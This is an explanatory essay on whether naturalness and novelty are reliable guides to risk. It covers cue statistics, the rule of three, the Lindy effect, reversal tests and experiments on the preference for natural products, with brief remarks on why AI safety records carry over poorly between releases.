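# How Reliable Naturalness and Novelty Are as Guides to AI Risk

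## What the heuristics are and how to test them

People often judge how dangerous something is by two easily seen features, whether it is natural or artificial and whether it is old or new. Psychologists call such rules of thumb heuristics. The naturalness heuristic is to judge something safer or better because it is natural, and riskier or worse because it is artificial. The novelty heuristic is to judge something riskier because it is new or unfamiliar. Both affect what people eat, which medicines they accept and which technologies they want governments to restrict. Evidence that people judge this way does not show whether artificial or new things actually do more harm.

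A West German company began selling thalidomide, a synthetic sedative, in 1957. Pregnant women took it for morning sickness, and it caused severe malformations in about 10,000 babies before the company withdrew it in 1961. Genetically modified food was just as new and artificial when it came to market in the 1990s, but the evidence suggests that it is as safe for human health as food from conventional breeding, according to *Actually, natural is neutral* (Scott and Rozin, 2020). Someone who distrusted both products for being artificial and new would have been right only about thalidomide.

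Two cases are too few to show how reliable the warning sign was. Both products were also artificial and new, so they leave out every harmful thing that was natural. In the 1990s, for example, American shops sold weight-loss remedies containing ephedra, a shrub native to central Asia. Its active compound constricts blood vessels and can raise the risk of stroke, and Scott and Rozin connect its use with dozens of deaths in the United States before the 2003 ban. A fair test has to count cases like this one, as well as the many things, natural or artificial, new or old, that hurt nobody.

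### Four ideas that people run together

The naturalness heuristic depends on what people mean by "natural", which is mostly a matter of history. People rate tomato paste with added sugar as less natural than plain paste. If the maker then takes the sugar out again they rate the result as less natural still, although its contents now match the original. Scott and Rozin conclude that the heart of the everyday meaning is being untouched by humans. This limits what the heuristic could possibly get right. Two products with identical contents will do identical things to a body, so a history of human handling can predict harm only indirectly, either because handled things tend to differ in content or because people have had less time to learn about them. (The appeal to nature is the same idea put as an argument: this is natural, therefore it is good or safe. A person can follow the heuristic for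 years without ever making the argument.)

The novelty heuristic concerns time and familiarity, and what counts as new depends on who is judging and what the thing is used for. Smiley and Fisher (2022), in *The Golden Age Is Behind Us*, found that people rate an unfamiliar technology more favourably when they read that it dates from before they were born. Ephedra was an old remedy in Chinese medicine, but its use in American diet pills was new.

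Natural things are often old, so the two properties are easy to confuse, but a thing can have one without the other. Arsenic is natural and has been known as a poison for centuries. A herb that a botanist found last year is natural and new. Margarine, which a French chemist patented in 1869, is artificial and old. The herb and the margarine are the useful test cases because the two heuristics imply opposite judgments about each. When a thing is both artificial and new, as thalidomide was, its record cannot show which of the two features was responsible for the harm.

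Status quo bias affects choices between options, whether or not any of them is dangerous. *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) showed that people chose an option more often when it was presented as the current arrangement. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines the bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. On this definition, students who refuse to swap a mug they have just received for a chocolate bar may not be biased, because they may have grown fond of the mug, and Bostrom and Ord do not count fondness as an error. The philosopher Jacob Nebel argues that favouring what already exists can be fully rational, since the existence of a valuable thing may give us a reason to favour it over possible replacements. The dispute is partly about the word "bias". If it means preferring the existing state of affairs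 more than its merits warrant, then Nebel's point is that those merits may include the fact that it exists.

Status quo bias can favour the artificial, as when a household that has cooked with margarine for thirty years refuses butter. People accused of this bias for opposing a change can, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge, accuse its supporters of a bias towards the new, but neither accusation settles whether the change is dangerous.

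The precautionary principle is a family of rules for action. In Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This rule is fairly weak, since it only removes an excuse for delay. Stronger versions forbid an activity that might do great harm until somebody has shown that its risks are acceptable. The OECD describes versions ranging from very weak to very strong, and critics and defenders of precaution often have different ones in mind.

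None of these rules has to rest on naturalness or novelty. *Precautionary Principles*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives asbestos as a case that motivated them, because proof of its link with lung disease came too late to prevent severe damage. Asbestos is a naturally occurring mineral, and builders and manufacturers had used it for decades by then.

### Three things "unnatural" can mean

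When people call a technology unnatural, they may mean that it is dangerous, that nobody yet knows its dangers, or that it is wrong or distasteful whatever its effects. *Ideas about naturalness in public and political debates* (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, 2015) reviewed twenty years of British newspaper articles, parliamentary debates and reports, and concluded that words like "natural" and "unnatural" often serve as placeholders for other values and concerns. Of the outlooks it distinguishes, trust in "the wisdom of nature" is mostly about risk, while beliefs about the proper purpose of living things, disgust and religious objections are mostly about right and wrong.

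The claim of danger is the simplest. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics quotes someone in *The Sun* in 2013 who felt reassured that stem cells were safe because they "aren't man-made like Botox". Such a claim can be checked, and this one fails because the active ingredient of Botox is a bacterial toxin and among the deadliest poisons known.

The claim of ignorance is subtler and better founded. A person can grant that a new crop has harmed nobody so far and still worry about effects that would take twenty years to appear. Scott and Rozin reply that such fears are possible about anything new, and that they could have blocked antibiotics, water filtration and computers. That is a good reason not to treat ignorance as a veto, but it is weaker evidence that the worry is misplaced. Those three inventions were picked in hindsight because they turned out well, and people could once have raised the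 same fear just as easily about thalidomide. The claim is also more about newness than artificiality, since it applies equally to the herb from last year. Dated harm records can test it by showing how often serious harm came to light late, and after how much observed use. That amount of use is a product's exposure record, which old products usually have and new ones lack.

The moral claim can't be checked against harm records, as the claims of danger and ignorance can, so it doesn't bear on whether naturalness and novelty are reliable guides to risk. In a 2008 parliamentary debate, a speaker objected that creating hybrid embryos "undermines our dignity". Scott and Rozin report that most opponents of genetically modified food agree that they would oppose it "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". Some of these opponents may have meant only that consequences matter little to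 them, as Scott and Rozin allow. Either way, an injury count could neither refute nor support the objection, because someone can consistently believe that a food is harmless and that making it is wrong. The mistake is to treat the feeling that making it is wrong as evidence that the food is toxic.

Testing the naturalness heuristic requires a fixed definition of "natural", which is hard to find. *Conspiracy beliefs and the preference for natural treatments in medical decision-making* (Gagliardi, 2025) notes that the word has no clear scientific definition. If it means free of human intervention, cooking is unnatural. If it means everything in the natural world, it covers too much to be useful. What people call unnatural also changes over time. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics gives the example of heart transplants, which people once criticised as unnatural and now widely accept as normal.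 If inventions stop being called unnatural once they have turned out well, those still called unnatural will look worse than a random sample of inventions would. A test therefore has to classify things as natural or artificial by a fixed rule, ideally before anyone knows how they turned out.

### What a cue is worth

A cue is an easily seen feature, such as being synthetic or new, that people use to judge something harder to see, such as danger. A cue's usefulness depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how often it appears among harmful things divided by how often it appears among harmless ones. A ratio of 1 means the cue provides no information about harm.

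In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 substances are harmful. The base rate, which is the chance that a substance is harmful when nothing else is known about it, is therefore 10%. A weak cue and a strong cue each appear in 60% of the harmful substances, but the weak cue also appears in 50% of the harmless ones, and the strong cue in only 20%.

| | Weak cue | Strong cue |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful substances with the cue (of 100) | 60 | 60 |
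| Harmless substances with the cue (of 900) | 450 | 180 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.2 | 3 |
| Chance of harm when the cue is present | about 12% | 25% |
| Chance of harm when the cue is absent | about 8% | about 5% |

The 12% is the 60 harmful substances that have the weak cue divided by all 510 substances that have it. For the strong cue, 60 divided by 240 gives 25%. Multiplying odds also gives 25% for the strong cue. The base rate of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and a likelihood ratio of 3 turns them into 3 to 9, which is 3 chances in 12.

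In this example, knowing that a substance is synthetic barely changes the odds that it is harmful, because 60% of harmful substances are synthetic but so are half of the harmless ones. A newspaper could truthfully report only the 60% figure and make this weak cue seem strong. Lists of harmful artificial things and lists of natural poisons have the same defect, however long they are, because they leave out the harmless substances.

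The base rate matters as much as the cue. The strong cue would raise the chance of harm from 1% to about 3% if only 10 of the 1,000 substances were harmful, but from 50% to 75% if half of them were. Two people can therefore agree about how informative novelty is and still disagree about how dangerous a particular new thing is, because they started from different classes of comparable cases.

### When a weak cue justifies caution

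Acting on a cue can lead to false alarms, where a harmless thing is treated as dangerous, and misses, where a dangerous thing is treated as harmless. Avoiding every substance with the weak cue produces 450 false alarms and 40 misses. Using the strong cue instead reduces the false alarms to 180 but leaves the misses at 40.

Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how bad each error is. Suppose a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and count each false alarm as 1 unit of harm. Avoiding nothing leads to 100 misses, or 1,000 units. Avoiding everything leads to 900 false alarms, or 900 units. Following the weak cue leads to 450 false alarms and 40 misses, or 850 units, which is less than either. So a cue can be worth following even if a substance it flags has an 88% chance of being harmless.

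This reasoning is sound, but it proves less than people who rely on it tend to assume. Avoiding a substance is the better choice when the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm exceeds the odds against the substance being harmful. Those odds are 7.5 to 1 with the weak cue and 11.25 to 1 without it. The cue therefore changes the best decision only when a miss is between 7.5 and 11.25 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range, it is better to avoid nothing. Above it, it is better to avoid everything, including natural substances. The range is much wider for the strong cue, from 3 to 18. If the stakes are too high to take chances with a synthetic chemical, they are usually a reason to be just as careful with a herb.

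False alarms also do more harm than they first appear to. *Natural Is Better* (Behavioral Scientist, 2021) describes a survey of more than 3,700 Canadians about COVID-19 vaccination by the research firm BEworks. The firm's staff were struck by how often people endorsed the belief that the body's "natural defenses" would protect it better than a vaccine. Anyone who refused the vaccine for that reason raised a false alarm about the vaccine and risked a miss about the virus. But if the response to a warning is a few months of extra testing rather than avoidance, a false alarm does little harm, and even a weak cue may be reason enough to test. Much of the debate over precaution is about how much harm false alarms have done in practice.

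### What different kinds of evidence can show

Experiments that change only a label can show that people use a cue, but not that the cue is reliable. Careful researchers keep these questions separate. Protzko and Schooler, in *What I Didn't Grow Up With Is Dangerous*, study why each generation thinks that new technologies corrupt the young, and they expressly make no claim about whether a given technology does harm. Theoretical arguments from evolution or long use can give reasons to expect a likelihood ratio above 1 and indicate where to expect it, but they cannot determine its size.

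Measuring how reliable the heuristics are requires harm records, but a count of injuries means little without a record of exposure. Regulation also distorts the comparison, because regulators use naturalness as a cue too. Behavioral Scientist reports that the US Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act holds supplements to lower safety and production standards than conventional medicines. Synthetic drugs must go through trials that weed out many dangerous candidates before they are sold, while herbal pills can be sold without such trials. If the drugs on sale then have a better safety record, the trials may be the reason. Reviews of past warnings come closest to counting false alarms and misses directly, though a warning that people heeded in time can later look like a false alarm because the harm never happened.

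The heuristics are harder to test on AI because every AI system is artificial and nearly all are recent, so neither cue does much to separate dangerous systems from safe ones. At most, the cues help compare AI as a whole with other technologies. Surveys can measure how worried the public is and what people are worried about. The safety records of systems in use measure harm at the abilities those systems had, under the conditions in which people used them. Scored forecasts can test a habit close to status quo bias, which is predicting that things will stay as they are now (the no-change forecast). Expert estimates of catastrophe can't be scored against outcomes, so they are evidence of what informed people believe and how much they disagree.

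## Theoretical reasons why natural or old things might be safer

There are three main reasons to expect natural or old things to be safer than artificial or new ones. Organisms evolve defences against dangers their ancestors often met. People tend to give up things that hurt them, so whatever is still in use after centuries may be better than what they abandoned. Long use also gives people time to notice harms. Each argument holds under some conditions, and none covers everything natural or everything old.

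### Adaptation

The human body copes with many hazards that our ancestors met regularly. It repairs sun-damaged skin, breaks down small amounts of alcohol, and detects many plant poisons by their bitter taste. We can reasonably expect these defences to work better against old hazards than against a compound that no chemist had made before 1950.

This argument applies to things people's ancestors were exposed to, not to natural things in general. A medicinal plant from another continent may be as foreign to a European body as a new synthetic drug. Plants evolve too, and many have evolved poisons that stop animals from eating them.

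Adaptation is also slow. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) reports that for the last 5,000 to 10,000 years, dairy consumption has favoured people who can digest milk sugar after infancy, yet only about 35% of the world's adults can. The paper also describes a recessive mutation that raises reproductive success by 0.1% and starts out in 0.01% of a population. It needs 9,200 generations to reach half the population, or about 230,000 years at 25 years per generation. At that generation length, people have had only twelve generations to adapt to a food they started eating three centuries ago.

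Natural selection does little about harm that comes late in life, because by then most people have had their children. For example, one variant of the APOE gene makes diarrhoea less common in childhood but Alzheimer's disease more common later. Evolved defences should therefore protect people better against poisons that kill quickly than against anything that causes cancer in old age.

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turned this reasoning into a test for attempts to improve the human body, such as a pill for better memory. They call it the evolutionary optimality challenge. If the change would be an improvement, they ask, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" Evolution produced eyes and brains that no engineer can match, so a seemingly easy improvement that hasn't evolved may have a hidden drawback. For example, mice engineered to have better memories were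 also more sensitive to pain.

Bostrom and Sandberg describe three ways in which people can still improve on what evolved:

- **Conditions have changed.** The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy. That was a heavy cost when food was scarce, but it matters little to someone with a full refrigerator. A treatment that gave people more mental energy and burned more calories would therefore meet the challenge. Drugs that cut down sleep do not meet it so easily, because sleep has other functions, which scientists understand poorly.
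- **People's goals differ from evolution's.** Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and people want other things as well. Contraceptives are the plainest case. Nobody needs to suspect a hidden flaw in them to explain why humans never evolved a way to switch off their fertility.
- **Evolution could not get there.** No organism makes diamond, so the fact that nobody has diamond teeth is no evidence against them. Selection also moves in small steps. The appendix may survive because a smaller one is more prone to infection, so that only losing it altogether would help. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria and two copies cause a dangerous anaemia. It would be best for everyone to have exactly one, but when both parents have one copy, each child has a 25% chance of inheriting two.

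If none of these answers fits a proposed change, Bostrom and colleagues expect the change to fail or backfire. They advise great caution if nobody can work out why the trait is missing, although good experimental evidence or long experience of the treatment can outweigh this concern. A convincing answer removes only the special reason for pessimism, and the treatment still needs testing for ordinary side effects.

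The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan criticised the approach in 2011 for assuming that evolution's products are close to optimal. Bostrom and colleagues reply that overrating evolution would only make their test give more false alarms, so a proposal that still passed would be even more credible. The reply seems right, but the test is also weak because plausible stories about evolution are easy to make up. For example, someone selling a memory pill can probably think of a reason why better memory would have been useless on the savannah, and if that reason is false, the test will miss a danger.

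The challenge also supports a much weaker claim than the naturalness heuristic. It is a reason for caution about altering an evolved body, whether with a herbal pill or a synthetic one. For example, the herb ephedra narrows blood vessels, and one could ask why people had not evolved narrower vessels if these were good for them.

### Survival

Products and customs go through a kind of selection even without genes, because people drop the ones that fail. Many kinds of thing show a pattern called the Lindy effect, in which the longer something has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, credits the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot with first stating it clearly, in 1982. The writer Nassim Taleb later extended it to anything without a natural limit on its lifespan, such as a book or a technology.

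In its exact form, the Lindy effect means that a thing's expected remaining life is always the same multiple of its present age. Call the age *t* and the multiple *p*, and let *S*(*t*) be the probability of lasting beyond age *t*. The expected remaining life is the area under the curve *S* beyond *t*, divided by *S*(*t*). Setting this equal to *pt* and differentiating gives *S*′(*t*)/*S*(*t*) = −(1 + 1/*p*)/*t*. The solution, which *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) uses to estimate how long signals from alien technologies might last, is a Pareto distribution:

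*S*(*t*) = (*t*₀/*t*)^α, where α = 1 + 1/*p* and *t*₀ is the minimum lifespan.

Since *p* is 1/(α − 1), a thing of age *t* has an expected remaining life of *t*/(α − 1). For a book that has been in print for 40 years, that is 40 more years if α is 2 and 20 if α is 3.

The average remaining life overstates how much longer a typical book will stay in print. With α at 2, a 40-year-old book has a (40/80)², or 25%, chance of reaching 80, and half of such books go out of print within 17 years. The average remaining life is as high as 40 years because a few books last for centuries. Ord points out that the average and median remaining life cannot both equal the present age, so people who expect an old thing to last "as long again" need to decide which they mean.

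Taleb takes long survival as a sign that a thing grows more robust with time. Ord shows that older things can be more likely to keep surviving even if none of them grows more robust. If 1,000 sturdy machines each have a 1% chance of breaking in any year, and 1,000 flimsy ones each have a 50% chance, about a quarter of the 2,000 machines break in the first year. After five years, roughly 951 sturdy machines and 31 flimsy ones still work, and only 2.6% of these break in the following year. The failure rate falls because the surviving machines are mostly sturdy ones, even though no machine has become stronger.

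The effect can appear even among things that wear out, as long as they differ enough to begin with and do not deteriorate too fast. Human death rates rise too steeply with age for the effect to appear, so a woman of ninety cannot expect another ninety years. Ord adds that a thing's age is most useful as a guide when it is the only relevant information. An insurer can estimate the woman's remaining years far better from life tables than from a general rule about old things.

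Even when the rule is right, it can be vague. The astrophysicist Richard Gott predicted how long each of the 44 plays running on Broadway on one day in 1993 would last, using only how long it had already run. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within his 95% confidence ranges. But the range for a play that had been open for a year was about nine more days to 39 more years.

The Lindy effect also predicts how long people will keep using something, not whether it is safe. Inferring safety from it requires assuming that people stop using what harms them, and they often don't. Europeans smoked tobacco for more than three centuries before studies in the 1950s convinced most doctors that it causes lung cancer. The link was hard to notice because the cancer takes decades to appear and many smokers never get it. Physicians had known since antiquity that lead was poisonous, but it was cheap and useful, and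 oil companies profited from adding it to petrol while other people's children breathed the fumes. Many drinkers know that alcohol damages the liver but keep drinking because they enjoy it.

People are good at giving things up when the harm is quick, has an obvious cause, and falls on the person deciding whether to continue. They will stop eating a mushroom that kills within days, for example. So a long history of use should be better evidence of safety against sudden poisoning than against chronic disease. Natural selection also acts only weakly against diseases of later life, so neither adaptation nor survival offers much assurance about slow harms.

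### Exposure and the rule of three

A long record of use is informative even if nobody changes their behaviour because of it. Surgeons in the 1990s were reporting series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that a disaster may not have happened yet, and that a simple formula gives the highest risk consistent with such a record.

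Suppose a product harms each user independently with probability *p*. The chance that *n* users all escape harm is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so if the true risk were higher than 3/*n*, the chance of a clean record would be less than 1 in 20. The rule of three therefore takes 3/*n* as the 95% upper bound on the risk. Eypasch and colleagues recommend it for samples of more than 30.

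After 3,000 uses without harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm is 1 in 1,000. A product that harmed 1 user in 1,000 would have about a 5% chance of such a record, so the record does not quite rule out that rate. A product that harmed 1 user in 10,000 would have a 74% chance of the same record, and would injure about 1,000 people if ten million then used it once each.

But it would be a mistake to treat a new product as if its risk were as high as the upper bound. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) considers a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients to make scans clearer. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. None of the first 167 patients to receive the new one has such a reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's rate. A doctor who compared those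 two figures would stay with the old agent, and would reject any new agent, however safe, until about 2,000 patients had taken it without a serious reaction.

The comparison is unfair because it compares a near-worst case for the new agent with the average for the old one. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that decision makers who use the rule of three to compare treatments may mix methods in this way and reach incoherent assessments. Regulators still rely on the rule for side effects that did not occur in a drug's trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make such effects look more common than they are.

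Winkler and colleagues start instead from what a doctor could have believed before the trial. They suppose the doctor expected the new agent's risk to be the same as the old one's, 0.15%, but saw a 5% chance that it was more than five times as high. After 167 patients without a reaction, the expected risk falls to 0.022%, and there is a 95% chance that the true risk is below 0.11%. The size of the drop depends on how firm the doctor's initial opinion was. If that opinion carried as much weight as data on 5,000 patients, the trial would lower the expected risk only to about 0.145%.

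Newness widens the range of risks that a product might have but does not by itself raise its expected harm. The expected harm of an untried product comes from the base rate among similar products. Assuming no prior knowledge gives absurd results. Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that if every probability of failure is equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next trial fails after *n* successes is 1/(*n* + 2). For an untried product, this chance is one half, but very few products on sale injure half of their users.

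An old product with a clean record will often have a lower expected harm than an untried rival, because the record has lowered the estimate of its harm. This doesn't apply to an old product with a bad record. The old contrast agent, with 15 reactions in every 10,000 patients, might well be more dangerous than its untried rival.

Assuming the worst is not even reliably cautious, because it can make another danger seem smaller. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive result after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gave a false-positive rate of at most 3 in 13,000. With that pessimistic figure, her chance of having the disorder seemed to be less than 2%, but a realistic estimate of the test's error rate put it at about 5%. Similarly, exaggerating the risk of a new vaccine can make the disease look like the safer choice.

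### When a record carries over

A clean record is evidence only about harms that somebody would have noticed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. The answers can differ between groups of patients. If a trial of 3,000 patients found no harm but only 150 of them were over eighty, the upper bound on the risk for people of that age is 2%, rather than the 0.1% for the whole trial.

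Even a careful safety record may not apply to the next case if the product has changed. Ephedra's record in Chinese medicine came from particular preparations, doses and patients, so it provided little evidence about American diet pills. A change matters when it affects how the product could do harm. A medicine's record still applies if only the label on the bottle changes, but most of it may not apply at a new dose.

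The harm may also take years to appear. Following 3,000 people for one year and following 150 people for twenty years both give 3,000 person-years of observation, but only the longer study could detect a cancer that takes fifteen years to develop. A one-year study would miss it even with a million participants. For delayed harms, the length of the record can therefore matter more than the number of users, and rapid testing of a new product cannot replace the long record of an old one.

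The rule of three also assumes that trials are independent. If one levee protects 3,000 houses and has held for ten years, there have been only ten trials, one for each year, because a breach would flood every house at once. With so few trials, the exact upper bound on the annual risk of a flood is about 26%. Treating the record as 30,000 independent house-years would wrongly put that risk below 1 in 10,000. The same problem arises when thousands of patients receive a drug from a single batch, or when many banks rely on the same risk model.

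AI systems do not easily meet several of these conditions. Each new model is partly a new product, so frequent releases reset part of the track record. More of it carries over when the old and new models share more of their training methods, safeguards and uses. Copies of a model also share its faults, so a million uneventful conversations are not a million independent trials. The years before capable systems existed do not count as exposure, so they provide no evidence about how safe those systems are. For example, decades passed without an AI carrying out a cyberattack on its own, but for most of that time no AI could have done so.

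### The reversal tests

Someone who prefers things as they are may be relying on one of these arguments, or may just have a status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord designed the reversal test to help tell which. Their main example is a medically safe way of raising human intelligence. If someone thinks raising it would have bad consequences overall, the test is to ask whether lowering it would be good. Most people who oppose the increase would also oppose the decrease, which commits them to thinking that the present level is better than any level slightly above or below it. Few possible levels can have that property, so it would be a striking coincidence if the present one did. People who oppose both changes therefore need to explain why the present level would be special, and if they can't, status quo bias becomes a likely reason for their view.

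Bostrom and Ord accept that such explanations exist. Evolution probably did settle on a good ratio of heart size to body size, because it would have weeded out people whose hearts were much too big or too small. They do not think this reasoning applies to intelligence, since modern life makes different demands on the mind and food is no longer scarce. Another possible explanation is that changing would be too much trouble. The metric system may be better than American units but still not worth switching to. For intelligence, Bostrom and Ord reply that work such as rewriting school curricula would be needed only once, while the benefits would be permanent.

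The third explanation is risk: it can be sensible to leave things alone when the likely gains from a change are small and the possible losses are large. Bostrom and Ord answer that an uncertain change can also bring unexpected gains. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as people are now. Its members could hardly have foreseen literature or science. Uncertainty is a reason to refuse a change only when the expected losses outweigh the expected gains. Similarly, a new drug's wide range of possible risks does not by itself raise its expected harm.

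To deal with these explanations together, Bostrom and Ord propose a double reversal test:

1. A poison gets into the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but a safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. It seems clear that people should take the therapy.
2. Many years later, the poison is about to disappear. As their brains recover, people will become more intelligent than they were before the poison arrived. It would seem absurd to add more poison to the water to prevent this.
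3. People end up just as they would have if they had taken the therapy without ever being poisoned. Anyone who accepts the first two judgments therefore has a strong reason to favour the therapy in a world without the poison.

Bostrom and Ord argue that the judgment in step 2 already takes account of adaptation, the costs of change and risk, because all of these would also be reasons to stop intelligence from rising. This is doubtful for the risks of a real technology. By step 2, the whole population has lived with the therapy for many years, so there is evidence about its safety that didn't exist when it was new. A careful person could refuse to undo it then and still refuse to introduce it today. Bostrom and Ord rule this out by stipulating that the therapy is medically safe, but with most new treatments, safety is what is in dispute. Their argument is stronger against worries about the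 social effects of higher intelligence, since nobody has experience of those even in step 2.

Neither test always favours change. Bostrom and Ord accept that making everyone four inches taller might bring no net benefit, because people have built their houses and vehicles for their current heights. They also think that the philosopher Michael Sandel may pass the reversal test, because he opposes genetic enhancement for giving parents too much control over their children's traits and seems to think that parents already have too much. Clarke (2016) argues that defenders of the status quo can also meet the burden of proof in a way that Bostrom and Ord overlook, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they suppose.

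The test needs a quantity that can go up or down, so it has no obvious use on a yes-or-no question, such as whether to allow a genetically modified crop. But it does apply to some disputes about naturalness. Suppose a town refuses to add fluoride to its water because it believes the natural level is best, and would also refuse to filter any out. It would have to explain why the local rocks happen to supply the right dose. It might reasonably answer that filters are expensive, but their expense is no reason to think that the natural level is the safest one.

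## Experiments on preferences for the natural and the existing

Experimenters can remove the usual reasons for preferring natural or old things by telling people that two options are equally safe and effective. Most people still choose the natural one. People also support an option more when they hear that it is already in place or has been around for a long time.

### Natural and synthetic products

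In 2004, the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues published two studies of the preference for natural things, one with undergraduates and one with a representative sample of American adults. People preferred natural items, more strongly for foods than for medicines, and often gave health as their reason. The researchers then specified that the natural and artificial versions were equally healthy or, for medicines, equally effective, and the great majority of those who had preferred the natural version still did. Most still preferred it even when the two versions were chemically identical.

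People can prefer one of two identical products for its origin without making a factual mistake. But some beliefs about natural products are wrong. *Americans believe in the benevolence of nature* found that American adults thought some natural products were better than their artificial counterparts when they were worse.

Meier and Lappas (2016), in *The Influence of Safety, Efficacy, and Medical Condition Severity*, ran five studies of hypothetical medical decisions with 1,223 people. In the first two, about 79% chose a drug made from plants over a synthetic one, although both were equally safe and effective. The preference appeared for both minor and serious conditions. A sizeable share chose the natural drug even when it was less safe or less effective. This result matters more than the 79%, because these people gave up some safety or effectiveness to get the natural drug, while people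 who think two drugs are equally good lose nothing by choosing the natural one.

*Do Physicians Prefer Natural Drugs?* compared physicians from leading American medical schools with members of the public recruited online. Everyone read about two drugs, one made from ingredients found in nature and the other from ingredients not found in nature. Each drug had been studied for 20 years, worked in 85% of users and caused serious side effects in 0.5%. When asked to pick one, 79.2% of the physicians and 87.5% of the others chose the natural drug, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When asked which they would prescribe to a patient, 74.3% of the physicians chose the natural drug.

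A second study in the same paper let people say they had no preference. On a scale where 5 meant no preference, 7 a moderate preference for the natural drug and 9 a strong one, the public's average was 6.91 and the physicians' was 5.41. When choosing for a patient, the physicians averaged 5.15, which was not reliably different from no preference. So most of the physicians in the first study may have been using the label to break a tie, while the public had a real, moderate preference. Similarly, in an older survey of obstetricians and gynaecologists, 66% had no preference between a natural hormone therapy and an identical human-made one, while about 31% preferred the natural one and 3% the human-made one.

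In May 2026, the polling company Verasight asked 1,000 American adults about a similar treatment choice. Verasight's *Natural or synthetic* (2026) reports that 58% preferred the natural drug, 17% preferred the synthetic one and 25% had no preference. Of those with a preference, about 77% favoured the natural drug, close to what Meier and Lappas found when people had to choose. More than half of the natural drug's supporters said their preference was strong.

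All these choices were imaginary. Brian Meier and colleagues found the same preference in 2019 when people made a real choice, and then ran four more experiments to see whether people would act on it. Dolan (2024), in *People overwhelmingly choose “natural” products, from chocolate to drugs*, describes them:

- **A sports drink.** The researchers offered 174 students a natural or a synthetic drink that would supposedly improve their grip strength. Both were water.
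- **A blood-clotting drug.** They invited 52 students to test a natural or a synthetic drug through a finger prick. A research assistant in a lab coat set out gloves and alcohol wipes, but the prick was fake and nobody received a drug.
- **Chocolate.** They told 98 students that the cocoa, natural or synthetic, might upset their stomachs.
- **Stickers.** They let 200 people on and around a university campus keep a sticker printed with natural or synthetic ink.

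| Choice | Who chose | Share choosing natural |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary drug, equal risks (Meier and Lappas) | General public | about 79% |
| Imaginary drug, equal risks (*Do Physicians Prefer Natural Drugs?*) | General public | 87.5% |
| Same drug, for oneself | Physicians | 79.2% |
| Same drug, for a patient | Physicians | 74.3% |
| Sports drink (Dolan) | Students | 84% |
| Blood-clotting drug | Students who agreed to take part | 73% |
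| Chocolate | Students who agreed to take part | 84% |
| Sticker | People on or near a campus | 66% |

The later experiments show that the preference affects what people do as well as what they say, but they show less about its cause. A student told only that one clotting drug was natural and the other synthetic may have guessed that the natural one was safer. The 73% figure also leaves out the students who refused both drugs. The stickers are useful because ink on paper poses little health risk. The preference was weakest there, but most people still chose the natural ink, and they rated those stickers as better made and more appealing.

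Meier and colleagues also found in 2019 that they could weaken the preference by teaching people about it, and by explaining that neither natural nor synthetic substances are inherently good or bad. Medical training may have a similar effect, since the physicians' preference was much weaker when they could decline to choose. That comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the physicians were about twenty years older than the other participants and only about 9% of those the researchers emailed had answered.

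The preference may matter for health. *Do Physicians Prefer Natural Drugs?* cites a survey in which people who preferred a natural flu treatment to a synthetic one were less likely to get a flu vaccine. The survey doesn't prove that the preference kept them from getting vaccinated, since something else, such as distrust of doctors, could cause both.

### Existing and long-standing things

Experiments on status quo bias keep the options the same and vary which one is already in place. Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave 486 students a questionnaire about decisions such as how to invest an inheritance. Some students saw a neutral list of options. Others saw the same options with one described as the current arrangement, and the researchers varied which one. In one question, a highway safety commission had to divide its budget between safer cars and safer roads. When the list was neutral, 18% of students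 chose a 70–30 split. That share was 52% when 70–30 was the existing split and 16% when the existing split was a different one.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled all the questions to estimate how much an option gains from being the status quo. If a share *N* of people would choose an option from a neutral list, about 0.177 + 0.83*N* would choose it as the status quo. Two equally popular options would therefore split 59% to 41% if one were the status quo. With four, the status quo would get 38.5% and the others 20.5% each. Unpopular options gain the most, because 0.177 is a large addition to a small *N*.

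Another question measured the bias in money. The students imagined running a consulting firm that could move between an older building and a newer, better located one, with the new landlord paying the costs of the move. Those starting in the older building would pay only about 10% of the newer building's rent for the advantage of moving there. Those starting in the newer one wanted a rent cut of about 22% to leave. Both groups were pricing the difference between the same two buildings, so their answers should have been nearly equal.

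The original experiments were often too small to give precise results. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, calculated that those experiments had, on average, only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size reported. They repeated four of the questions with 311 Americans, and then with another 316 a year later, after publicly registering their plans. The bias reappeared in the questions about the safety budget, investments and job offers. It was strong for the safety budget, where the odds of people choosing an option were at least twice as high when it was already in place as when it was an alternative to the current one.

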